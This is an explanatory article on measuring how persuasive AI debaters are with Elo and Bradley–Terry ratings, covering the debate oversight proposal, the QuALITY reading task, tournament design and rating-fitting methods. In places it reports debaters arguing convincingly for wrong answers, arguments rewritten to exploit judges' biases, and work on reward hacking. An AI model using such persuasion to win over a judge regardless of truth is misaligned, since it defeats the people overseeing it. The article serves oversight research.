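# Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings for measuring how persuasive language-model debaters are

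## AI debate and the need to compare debaters

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising an AI system on questions that its supervisor cannot settle alone. Two language models argue for opposing answers, usually for a few rounds, and a judge reads the exchange and picks one. The judge can be a person or another language model, and is chosen to be less knowledgeable or less capable than the debaters. Researchers test the idea on questions whose answers they already know, so they can count how often the judge picks the right one.

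Researchers also want to know what happens as the debaters get better at arguing, so they need to measure how good each debater is. Several groups run tournaments between debaters of differing strength, record how often the judge sides with each, and convert the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess, or the closely related Bradley–Terry ratings. A debater in these tournaments is a language model together with its prompt and its sampling method (the procedure for drawing text from it), so one model counts as several debaters if it is run with different prompts or sampling methods.

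### The proposal and its central assumption

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum debate game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to rule on one small point about passports, without having compared the two places in full. Irving and colleagues argue that this is enough when both agents are strong, because an agent with a better objection would have used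 it. The single line of argument that the judge sees therefore carries information about all the lines the agents did not pursue.

"AI safety via debate" rests on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, an agent's best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. The paper treats the claim as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and not others, and it gives reasons for doubt. For instance, a judge might accept a false statement because it fits what the judge already believes, and no reply may change the judge's mind.

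An experiment with human judges gives the doubt some weight. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a cognitive bias, for example by adding jargon or length. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, which accused the culprit as often as it accused an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model judge, so the figure probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary change of style. The result doesn't refute the central claim, since a truthful debater can use the same tricks, but it does mean that debates are won partly for reasons unrelated to being right.

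In the original game, Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers, and both may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign one agent the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, as Irving and colleagues did in their own first test. They reasoned that if an honest agent beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and training an agent to win would make it honest. Assigning answers also helps with measurement, because experimenters can make the same debater argue the correct answer and then the incorrect one.

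### The QuALITY reading task

Debate is meant for cases where the debaters are more capable than the judge, which are hard to create in a laboratory. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that an advantage in knowledge stands in for one in reasoning. In their first test, the judge was a small image classifier that could not see the full image of a handwritten digit. Given six pixels chosen at random, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images.

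In debates in ordinary language, the text hidden from the judge is usually a short story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses stories and questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset described in *QuALITY: Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). The dataset's texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each comes with four-option questions by writers who had read the whole text. One of the easier questions is about the greatest fear of a character named Russell. The correct option is being lost and alone, and the wrong ones are being disappointed, losing his mind and living forever.

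To find the harder questions, Pang and colleagues gave five people per question 45 seconds each to answer with the text in front of them. They classed a question as hard if most of these people got it wrong but readers with unlimited time got it right. About half of the 6,737 questions are hard by this definition.

A debate uses two of the four options, the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two options and what the debaters write. The stories are fiction, mostly old science fiction, so general knowledge is almost no help to the judge. Michael and colleagues asked their human judges before each debate how likely each option was to be correct, and 91% of the time the probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

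Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran this task with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and most of the rating methods discussed here start from their design. A debate lasts three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and each may write at most 150 words. The judge therefore reads at most 900 words about a story several times that long.

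Debaters can quote the story, and a program marks the quotations that exactly match the text as verified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way of noticing.

In this task, the debaters' advantage over the judge is access to a text, which Khan and colleagues list among their limitations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and logic, where a weaker model judges stronger ones but nothing is hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. A debater's strength on QuALITY is therefore partly its skill at finding and presenting the right passage, and it is an open question how far that skill carries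 over to disputes with nothing to quote.

### Why debater strength matters

The basic result of a debate experiment is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Researchers usually measure it in self-play, where two copies of the same debater argue against each other. Because the two sides have equal skill, any advantage for the correct answer has to come from something else, ideally the fact that it is correct.

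The standard baseline for judge accuracy is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. One model, the consultant, argues alone for an answer, and the judge may ask it questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and an incorrect one otherwise. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people score highly. If people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, that method trains a model to sound right. Khan and colleagues allow a consultant 300 words per argument, so that the judge reads as much argument as in a debate.

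Consultancy is fragile because a more persuasive consultant can make the judge less accurate. Suppose the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. The judge is then right in 90% of the first cases and 30% of the second, which averages to 60%. If the consultant were so persuasive that the judge always agreed, accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as chance. In general, if the judge accepts correct answers at rate *c* and incorrect ones at rate *i*, accuracy is (1 + *c* − *i*)/2, so greater persuasiveness helps the judge only if it raises *c* more than *i*. In a debate, the judge cannot agree with both sides, so a debater has to argue more persuasively than an opponent to win.

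With human debaters, Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy. Later results depend on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after a debate about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, a fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

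Those results are for debaters of one fixed strength, but the case for debate is about what happens as AI systems improve. Stronger debaters are better both at defending wrong answers and at exposing the flaws in them. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the second improvement should outweigh the first and judge accuracy should rise. If not, accuracy could stay flat or fall, and debate would become less useful when people need it more. Kenton and colleagues therefore call it a key objective that judge accuracy should increase as AI capabilities grow.

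Plotting such a rise requires a measure of debater strength for the horizontal axis. Other research on supervising stronger systems already uses ratings this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier work on four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate at a given Elo gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. Success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

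### Persuasiveness as judge approval

General benchmark scores are one option for that axis. Carro and colleagues use them to establish that their debater is more capable than their judges, arguing that benchmarks capture a broad notion of capability. But a benchmark score applies to a model as a whole, so it can't distinguish two debaters that share a model but choose their arguments differently.

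Khan and colleagues instead use persuasiveness, which is how often a judge picks the answer a debater argues for, whether or not it is correct. Measuring it requires only the judge's verdicts, which is its main attraction because debate is meant for questions without an answer key. As Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a developer who had correct labels would simply train on them. They train debaters on mathematics problems and use the answers only for evaluation. Khan and colleagues likewise improve their debaters on QuALITY using only judge approval, then use the answer key to check whether accuracy also rose.

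Tuning for accuracy can also reward debaters for conceding. Developers train most language models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to argue for the incorrect answer. A concession leads the judge to the correct answer, so a debater that concedes whenever it is assigned the incorrect one can have high self-play accuracy despite being a poor debater. Measuring persuasiveness penalises these concessions, provided that the debater argues both sides equally often.

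Research on AI and politics uses "persuasiveness" in a different sense. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults talk with language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no such conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 percentage points.

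Studies of political conversations measure how much people's opinions change on issues where many already have views. A QuALITY judge starts with no view about Russell's fears and has to choose between two advocates. Neither measure can be converted into the other, so a debater that wins most of its debates may or may not be good at changing minds about taxation. The political conversations resemble consultancy more than debate because nobody argues the other side.

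### Why win rates are not enough

A study of debater strength needs debaters that vary in strength. Using different models gives some variation, and Khan and colleagues get more from best-of-N sampling. For every argument, the model writes N drafts, and a second model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo with N = 1 and GPT-4-Turbo with N = 16 are then two debaters with the same underlying knowledge. Like the judge, the model that picks the draft has not read the story, so it selects for what convinces an uninformed reader, whether the answer being defended is correct or incorrect. Best-of-N is also a proxy for training a model to win debates, and it takes far less computation.

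Self-play cannot rank debaters, because a debater that argues both sides against a copy of itself wins half the time by construction. Comparing debaters requires cross-play, in which different debaters argue against each other, directly producing a win rate for each pair.

Win rates from different pairings are hard to compare. A debater that wins 70% of its debates against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 55% against strong ones. Khan and colleagues had 20 debaters, which makes 190 possible pairings, but each debater played only four matches, so two debaters with the same win rate could have faced very different opponents. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reduces this problem with a complete round-robin, in which every pair of debaters meets and each argues both sides. Even then, adding a few weak debaters would raise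 the others' win rates without making them more persuasive.

Chess has the same difficulty, since no player meets every other. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out a way to estimate a number for each player from tournament results. He called this number a "playing strength", in the translation given by *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022). The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), and it is now named after them. Arpad Elo's chess ratings are a special case of it. In each version, the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other, so the same win rate against stronger opponents produces a higher rating.

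## Running the tournament: from debates to win rates

A tournament of debaters produces a win rate for each pair that met. The ratings come entirely from these win rates, so they depend on the experimenters' choices about which answers each debater defended, how the judge read the debates, which debaters faced each other, and what counted as a win.

### One match

In these tournaments, a match between two debaters covers a whole set of questions. Khan and colleagues used the same 291 QuALITY questions for every match. In the fourth round, GPT-4-Turbo met Claude 2.1, each writing one draft per argument, with another copy of GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The judge wrote out its reasoning and then named an answer. The experimenters ran each debate again with the debaters' answers swapped, and the judge read every debate in two orders. That made four verdicts per question and 1,164 for the match, of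 which GPT-4-Turbo won 58.2%.

Khan and colleagues define the win rate for a single assignment of answers. Let D₁ and D₂ be the debaters and J the judge. Question *i* has two candidate answers, *a*ᵢ₁ and *a*ᵢ₂, and D₁ defends the first. Over N questions, the win rate of D₁ is

ω₁(D₁, D₂, J) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[J(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ₁, *a*ᵢ₂) = *a*ᵢ₁]

The term in the sum is 1 if the judge picks D₁'s answer and 0 otherwise, so ω₁ is the share of questions on which D₁ convinces the judge. The order of the names matters because the debater named first always defends the first answer.

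### Swapping sides

Some answers are easier to defend than others. One line of the story may nearly settle the question, or the wrong option may happen to fit a striking scene. A debater with the easier answers would win more often without being more persuasive. Khan and colleagues therefore use a side swap: they run the match again with the assignments exchanged and average the two results. Written out, the average for D₁ is

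ω̄₁ = ½ [ω₁(D₁, D₂, J) + 1 − ω₁(D₂, D₁, J)]

The second run enters the average as one minus the win rate because D₂ now defends the first answer. Suppose the first answer is always correct, and D₁ wins 70% of the time when defending it, while D₂ wins 64%. D₁'s average is then ½ (0.70 + (1 − 0.64)) = 0.53, so most of its 70% win rate came from the answer it defended. Khan and colleagues call D₁ more persuasive than D₂ if the average exceeds one half, assuming that debaters perform equally well across all questions.

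Without the side swap, the assigned answers could easily affect win rates more than the debaters' skill. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key. In its simultaneous debates, the judge's verdicts on a given question agreed with one another 84.5% of the time on average, even though the models and their assigned sides varied.

The swap also pulls win rates towards one half. If the judge picks the same answer whoever defends it, each debater wins once, and the question contributes one half to the average. Suppose 60% of the questions are like that and D₁ wins 75% of the verdicts on the rest. Its overall win rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60. A win rate close to one half can therefore mean that the debaters are equally skilled, or that skill rarely affected the verdict.

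### Swapping order

Model judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, such as the one labelled A, and the strength of this bias varies by judge. Khan and colleagues counter it with an order swap, in which the judge reads the same debate a second time with the labels A and B exchanged and the other debater's argument first in each round. A judge that goes by position alone then decides once for each debater, so its bias cancels out.

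The same arguments can be reused when the debaters swap order, but one that refers to "Debater B" would be wrong after the swap. Khan and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that mention neither letters nor the opponent's name. When human judges could ask questions during the debate, they often referred to debaters by name or letter, so the experimenters had to run those debates separately in each order.

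Other groups randomise the order instead. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had their judge read each debate once, with the debaters in random order. Kenton and colleagues compared the two approaches and concluded that randomising is enough, because using both orders made no significant difference to mean judge accuracy and reduced its variance only slightly. However, they generated new debates for the reversed order, whereas Khan and colleagues kept the arguments fixed and changed only their presentation.

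The comparison by Kenton and colleagues also concerns judge accuracy, not win rate. Randomising the order removes position bias from a win rate on average, but when a verdict depends on position, chance still decides which debater wins. Judging the debate in both orders gives each debater one win in such cases. Since a second reading takes far less work than a second debate, swapping the order seems worthwhile in a tournament.

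Swapping the order of the arguments works only if the debaters write at the same time. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's argument from the current round before writing its own, so if the experimenters put the second argument first, the judge reads a reply to something nobody has said yet. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* uses both formats, with a "pseudo-swap" for the sequential one, which is a new debate in which the other model opens.

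Each model then has the last word once, which matters because the judge favoured the second speaker in most pairings. But a pseudo-swap is a weaker control than an order swap, which keeps the arguments the same, so that a changed verdict must come from the change of position or from randomness in the judge. In a pseudo-swap the arguments change too, so a changed verdict may also come from the advantage of replying last or from chance variation in what the models wrote.

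The sequential design also did not always swap the models' sides between debates. The opening model chose which stance to defend, and the other model had to take the opposite one. When the two models preferred opposite stances, the second debate repeated the assignments of the first.

### Choosing who plays whom

A round-robin among n debaters takes n(n − 1)/2 matches, so the number of matches grows roughly with the square of n. Doubling the pool from 20 debaters to 40 raises the total from 190 matches to 780. A match with 291 questions and a side swap takes 582 debates, in which each debater contributes 1,746 arguments. A best-of-16 debater has to draft at least 16 times as many, or almost 28,000. Research groups have made different tradeoffs between the number of debaters and the number of debates.

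| Study | Debaters | Pairing method | Pairs that met | Debates per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 20 | Swiss tournament, four rounds | 40 of 190 | 582 |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Checkpoints of one model | Round-robin | All | 866 |
| *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* | 4 | Round-robin | 6 of 6 | 290 in each format |
| Kenton and colleagues | 5 | Random sample of 512 debates | Random draws from 10 | About 51 on average |

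Khan and colleagues used a Swiss tournament, a format common in chess, in which nobody is knocked out and players meet opponents with similar records. They first ranked their 20 debaters using small preliminary tournaments. In the first round, the top seed played the second, the third played the fourth, and so on. The winner of each match got a point. They then sorted the list by points, and each debater played the nearest one it had not already met.

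With n debaters, this scheme takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, of n/2 matches each, so the total number of matches grows as n log n. Twenty debaters need 50 matches over five rounds, and forty need 120 over six. Khan and colleagues stopped after four rounds because they judged that the ratings were representative and that a fifth round would be a poor use of their budget.

Their published results illustrate the pairing rule. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 started near the bottom of the list and won its first two matches, both against other versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo. That made it one of five debaters with two points. The other four played each other, so it had to play someone with one point. Its opponent was the top seed, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, which had narrowly lost its opening match. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.9% of the verdicts.

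This was one of only two matches between a GPT-4-Turbo debater and a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater, out of 35 possible. The Swiss format favours matches between debaters of similar strength, which are the most useful for ranking neighbours correctly, and leaves most lopsided pairs unplayed. Estimates of how the strongest debaters would do against the weakest therefore rely mostly on chains of matches through the debaters in between.

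The starting order also partly determines which pairs meet. Khan and colleagues had assumed that every version of GPT-4-Turbo would beat every version of Claude 2.1, but the results contradicted this. More rounds would have given the sorting more chances to correct such mistakes. Points are a crude measure, since one debater earned a point for winning 50.4% of the verdicts in a match and another earned a point for winning 86.5%. But points determine only the pairings, and the ratings come from the win rates.

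With few debaters, a round-robin is practical. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to win debates against itself. They then ran two-round debates between checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) on 433 questions, with a side swap. Every pair met, so any two checkpoints can be compared without relying on a chain of other matches.

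Arnesen and colleagues' tournament had no opponents from outside the family. They convert each checkpoint's Elo score into its implied probability of beating the average debater in the pool, and report that as its win rate. The same checkpoint would get a different win rate in a pool with more early checkpoints, or with a few stronger models from elsewhere.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* uses a complete round-robin among four models. Each of the six pairs debates every question twice, swapping sides, which makes 12 debates per question. Each simultaneous debate is read and judged twice, giving 24 judgements. Over 145 questions, that comes to 1,740 debates and 3,480 judgements. This compares each pair thoroughly, but four debaters are a small sample for testing whether another quantity rises or falls with persuasiveness.

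Kenton and colleagues saved money on generating debates by using only opening arguments, which the debaters wrote without seeing each other's. Each argument can therefore be reused against any opponent, so the number of arguments needed grows with n instead of n². They sampled 512 pairings, split equally across their datasets, and had Gemini Pro 1.5 judge them.

Unlike a Swiss tournament, random sampling doesn't systematically neglect lopsided pairs, but it spreads few debates over many combinations of debaters and tasks, so each win rate is less precise. One-turn debates contain no rebuttals, so their ratings measure how well a debater opens, but the central claim behind AI debate is about how hard it is to refute a lie.

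### From verdicts to scores

The last choice is how to turn the judge's output on a question into a score. Suppose the question is why a story's captain turns the ship back. The correct answer is a fuel leak, and the tempting wrong answer is a mutiny. Debaters X and Y argue both sides, and the judge reads each debate in both orders, giving a probability for X's answer each time.

| Debate | X's answer | Probability for X's answer, X first | Probability for X's answer, Y first |
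|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel leak (correct) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Mutiny (incorrect) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Khan and colleagues score a debater by the share of verdicts it wins. The judge sides with X in both readings of the first debate and neither reading of the second, so X wins two of four verdicts and scores one half.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* gives each question in simultaneous debates a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which is the average of its four verdicts, and treats 0.5 as a tie. The average score over all questions equals the share of verdicts won, so scoring by question gives the same win rate as counting verdicts individually. Sequential debates have only two verdicts per question, so the possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1.

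Arnesen and colleagues average the judge's confidence in a debater over the two side assignments, and the debater wins the question if the average is above 50%. Their judge reads each debate only once, but the outcome here doesn't depend on which order it sees. X's average is between 52.5% and 60%, so X wins the question and scores 1. The judge was slightly more confident in the correct answer when X defended it than when Y did, and that difference decides the result. The rule is therefore sensitive to how the judge expresses confidence. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's stated probabilities were overconfident, and they fine-tuned it on human judgements before using it.

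Another rule determines the winner by combining the logarithms of the judge's probabilities across all the debates in a match. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses this rule in a Swiss tournament, where each match has four configurations to balance side assignment and speaking order. If the rule adds the logarithms, X also wins in the example.

Logarithms give great weight to nearly certain verdicts, though. Suppose the judge had given X's answer a probability of 0.001 in the last reading instead of 0.20. X would still win narrowly on average confidence over the four readings, at 0.51. But the log-probabilities would sum to about −8.4 for X and −4.6 for Y, so Y would win.

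If every question in a match went like the original example, X's win rate would be 50% by counting verdicts and 100% by average confidence. Real matches are more mixed, but the two rules still differ systematically. When the correct answer usually wins, counting verdicts produces many ties, and averaging confidence turns those ties into wins for whichever debater did slightly better. A 60% win rate under one rule is therefore not equivalent to 60% under the other, and the Elo ratings calculated from them are not on the same scale.

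Counting verdicts discards the judge's confidence, and the 50% threshold treats an average of 0.525 the same as one of 0.99. The threshold also merges the two side assignments into one result, so it cannot show whether X won by defending the truth well or by defending the falsehood well. Separating these requires keeping the results for each assignment apart, as Khan and colleagues do when they obtain 80 win rates from 40 matches.

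## Fitting Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings to win rates

Turning a tournament's win rates into ratings requires a formula that predicts a win rate from two ratings, and a procedure that finds the ratings whose predictions best fit the results. People use "Elo" for both, which is confusing because two groups can use the same formula and still get different ratings from the same matches.

### One model on two scales

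Khan and colleagues use the standard Elo formula. If debaters D₁ and D₂ have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted win rate of D₁ is

ω̂₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the prediction is one half. If D₁ is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the prediction is 1/1.1, or 90.9%, which is odds of 10 to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model looks different at first. As Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, writes it, each player *i* has a positive strength γᵢ, and

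P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A debater with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. The odds are the ratio of the two strengths, so the logarithm of the odds is a difference. Writing βᵢ for ln γᵢ,

ln [P / (1 − P)] = βᵢ − βⱼ

The unit of β is the logit. To convert to Elo points, let Eᵢ = 400 log₁₀ γᵢ. Then 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400) equals γ₂/γ₁, and the Elo formula becomes 1/(1 + γ₂/γ₁) = γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). So the Elo and Bradley–Terry formulas are equivalent, and one logit is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 Elo points.

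| Rating difference (Elo points) | Difference in logits | Predicted win rate of the higher-rated debater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76.0% |
| 300 | 1.73 | 84.9% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 99.0% |

Near a 50% win rate, adding 10 rating points raises the win rate by about 1.4 percentage points. The effect is much smaller at lopsided win rates, where a small change in win rate therefore corresponds to a large change in rating. Going from 50% to 51% takes 7 rating points, while going from 90% to 91% takes 20.

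Arpad Elo's own curve was slightly different. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution and made 200 points equal to one standard deviation. His table gives the stronger player 76% at a difference of 200 points, like the modern formula, but 98% at 600 points, where the modern formula gives 97%. According to Plus' *Deciding who's top*, the modern system uses the logistic curve above because weaker chess players win more often than the original curve predicted. Khan and colleagues describe each player's performance as normally distributed but fit the logistic curve. The choice of curve makes little difference at the rating differences common among debaters.

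There is also a theoretical argument for the logistic curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* proposes a measure of how simple a model of paired comparisons is, and proves that Bradley–Terry scores highest on it under plausible constraints. This makes Bradley–Terry a sensible default, but it is not evidence that judges' verdicts on debates follow the curve. Bradley's review *Paired Comparisons* lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas of application. Debate is more like the first two than like chess, because a judge's preference decides the winner.

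### Updating after every match

Chess federations have to rate players whose results arrive all year, so they update ratings as they go. After an event, a player's new rating is

R_new = R_old + K (S − Ŝ)

where S is the score, Ŝ is the score that the old ratings predicted, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Elo's book works through the case of Lajos Portisch, who had a rating of 2635 before a tournament at Wijk aan Zee in 1975. The ratings of his 15 opponents predicted a score of 9.66, and he scored 10.5. With K = 10, the value in international chess, his rating rose by 10 × 0.84 = 8.4 points. With K = 32, which the United States federation used, it would have risen by 27.

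A high K gives recent results more weight. Arpad Elo wanted this for players who improve or decline, but a debater in these experiments does not change, so its first debate is as informative as its last. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, A wins 60 of their 100 debates, and an experimenter updates both ratings after each debate with K = 32. A finishes about 400 points behind B if its wins all come first, and about 500 points ahead if its losses all come first. Shuffling the debates would remove these extremes, but the final ratings would still depend on the order.

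### Fitting all the matches at once

A batch fit takes all the results together, so their order has no effect. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the ratings that make the observed results most probable. If *i* beat *j* in wᵢⱼ debates and lost wⱼᵢ, the pair contributes

wᵢⱼ ln P + wⱼᵢ ln (1 − P)

to the log-likelihood, where P is the model's probability that *i* beats *j*. The method adds up the contributions of all pairs and looks for the ratings that make the total as large as possible.

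Adding the contributions assumes that the outcomes are independent, but debate verdicts are not quite independent because a judge often reads the same debate twice. If every pair has the same design, this dependence affects the uncertainty of the ratings more than the ratings themselves.

Hunter describes a simple way to find the maximum, which he traces back to Zermelo's 1929 paper. Start with any positive strengths and repeat

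γᵢ(new) = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [Nᵢⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)]

where Wᵢ is the number of debates that *i* won in total, and Nᵢⱼ is the number between *i* and *j*. The sum, multiplied by the old γᵢ, is the number of wins that the current strengths predict for *i*. So each pass multiplies a debater's strength by its actual wins divided by its predicted wins. Hunter calls this an MM algorithm, for minorization–maximization. Each pass replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that touches it at the current strengths and lies below it elsewhere, then maximises that function. The log-likelihood therefore never falls from one pass to the next.

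In this example, three debaters play 100 debates per pair. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. Each debater plays 200 debates, of which A wins 135, B wins 100 and C wins 65. If all strengths start at 1, the model predicts 100 wins for everyone, so the first pass gives strengths of 1.35, 1.00 and 0.65. With these strengths, the model predicts 57.4 wins for A against B and 67.5 against C, or 124.9 in all. A won 135, so its strength rises to 1.35 × 135/124.9 = 1.46. The table converts the strengths to Elo points and shifts them so that they average zero.

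| Pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +60 | +8 | −67 |
| 2 | +76 | +5 | −82 |
| 4 | +84 | +1 | −85 |
| 6 | +86 | 0 | −86 |

More passes change the ratings by less than a point. The final ratings predict that A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time. None of these predictions matches the data exactly, and no set of ratings could match all three results. A 60% win rate implies a gap of about 70 points, so the A–B and B–C results together put A 141 points above C. The direct matches between A and C put the gap at 191. The fitted gap of 172 lies between these two estimates. With 100 debates per pair, chance could easily cause a disagreement of this size.

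At the maximum of the likelihood, each debater's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A's predicted wins are 62.1 and 72.9, which add up to its actual total of 135. Elo uses the same condition to define an exact performance rating, the one at which "the expected game score is equal to the actual game score."

It also means that the fit depends only on how many debates each debater won and whom it played. Suppose A had beaten B 75% of the time, B had beaten C 75% of the time, and A had beaten C only 60% of the time. The totals would again be 135, 100 and 65, and maximum likelihood would again give +86, 0 and −86. The ratings would not show that A did worse against the weakest debater than against the middle one, but comparing the predicted win rates with the observed ones would.

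Hunter also covers extensions of the model, two of which fit debate tournaments. One adds a probability of a tie, which would suit studies that score a question as a draw when the verdicts split evenly. The other adds a home-field advantage, a number that multiplies the home player's strength. In a tournament without an order swap, the same number could measure how much a judge favours the debater it reads first.

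### Squared error instead of likelihood

Khan and colleagues use the Elo formula but neither of these procedures. They choose the ratings that minimise the total squared error

Σ (ω̂ᵢⱼ − ωᵢⱼ)²

where ωᵢⱼ is the observed win rate and ω̂ᵢⱼ is the predicted one. They find the minimum with BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that repeatedly moves all the ratings in a direction that reduces the error. With 20 debaters there are 19 independent rating differences to account for 40 matches, so some error remains unless the results happen to be perfectly consistent. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* also minimises squared error.

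In the three-debater example, minimizing squared error gives ratings of about +85, 0 and −85 instead of +86, 0 and −86. The two methods agree closely because the win rates are moderate and every pair has the same number of debates, and they diverge when either condition fails.

Lopsided win rates matter because they vary less by chance. Over 100 debates, the observed win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only about 2 if it is 95%. A five-point error in the predicted win rate is therefore much stronger evidence against the ratings in a lopsided match than in an even one. Likelihood penalizes the error more in the lopsided match, while squared error penalizes it equally in both.

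Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time. Maximum likelihood puts A 382 points above C and predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. Squared error puts A 353 points above C and predicts 88%. Both predictions are below 95%, and the squared-error prediction is lower because lopsided results have less influence on that fit.

The squared-error formula above also gives every match equal weight, whereas in the likelihood a match of 1,000 debates has 10 times as much weight as a match of 100. Equal weighting made no difference for Khan and colleagues, whose matches all had the same number of verdicts, but it would matter with randomly drawn pairings. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multiclass Probability Estimates* describes a method that fits win rates directly and keeps the weights. It minimises a weighted Kullback–Leibler distance, a measure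 of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For win rates, this gives the same ratings as maximum likelihood.

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, maximum likelihood is better than squared error because it uses the data more efficiently. Squared error has some appeal if the model fails in lopsided matches, for instance because the judge's mistakes let a weak debater win a few debates no matter how strong its opponent is. In a Swiss tournament, most matches are between debaters of similar strength, so the choice should have little effect on the ratings.

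### Debaters that never lose

Neither method can rate an undefeated debater. The Elo formula predicts a 100% win rate only when the rating difference is infinite, so raising the debater's rating always improves the fit. Elo notes in his book that a perfect score or a score of zero gives an indeterminate rating.

Hunter's general condition for finite ratings is that, however the players are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If one group won every match between them, repeatedly doubling the strengths of everyone in it would keep raising the likelihood. In Hunter's data from the 2002 NASCAR season, four of the 87 drivers had finished last in every race they entered, so he removed them before fitting.

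An optimiser such as BFGS may hide the problem. As the rating climbs, each step reduces the error by less, and the optimiser stops when the reduction falls below its tolerance. It then reports a large, finite rating that depends on the tolerance rather than on the debates.

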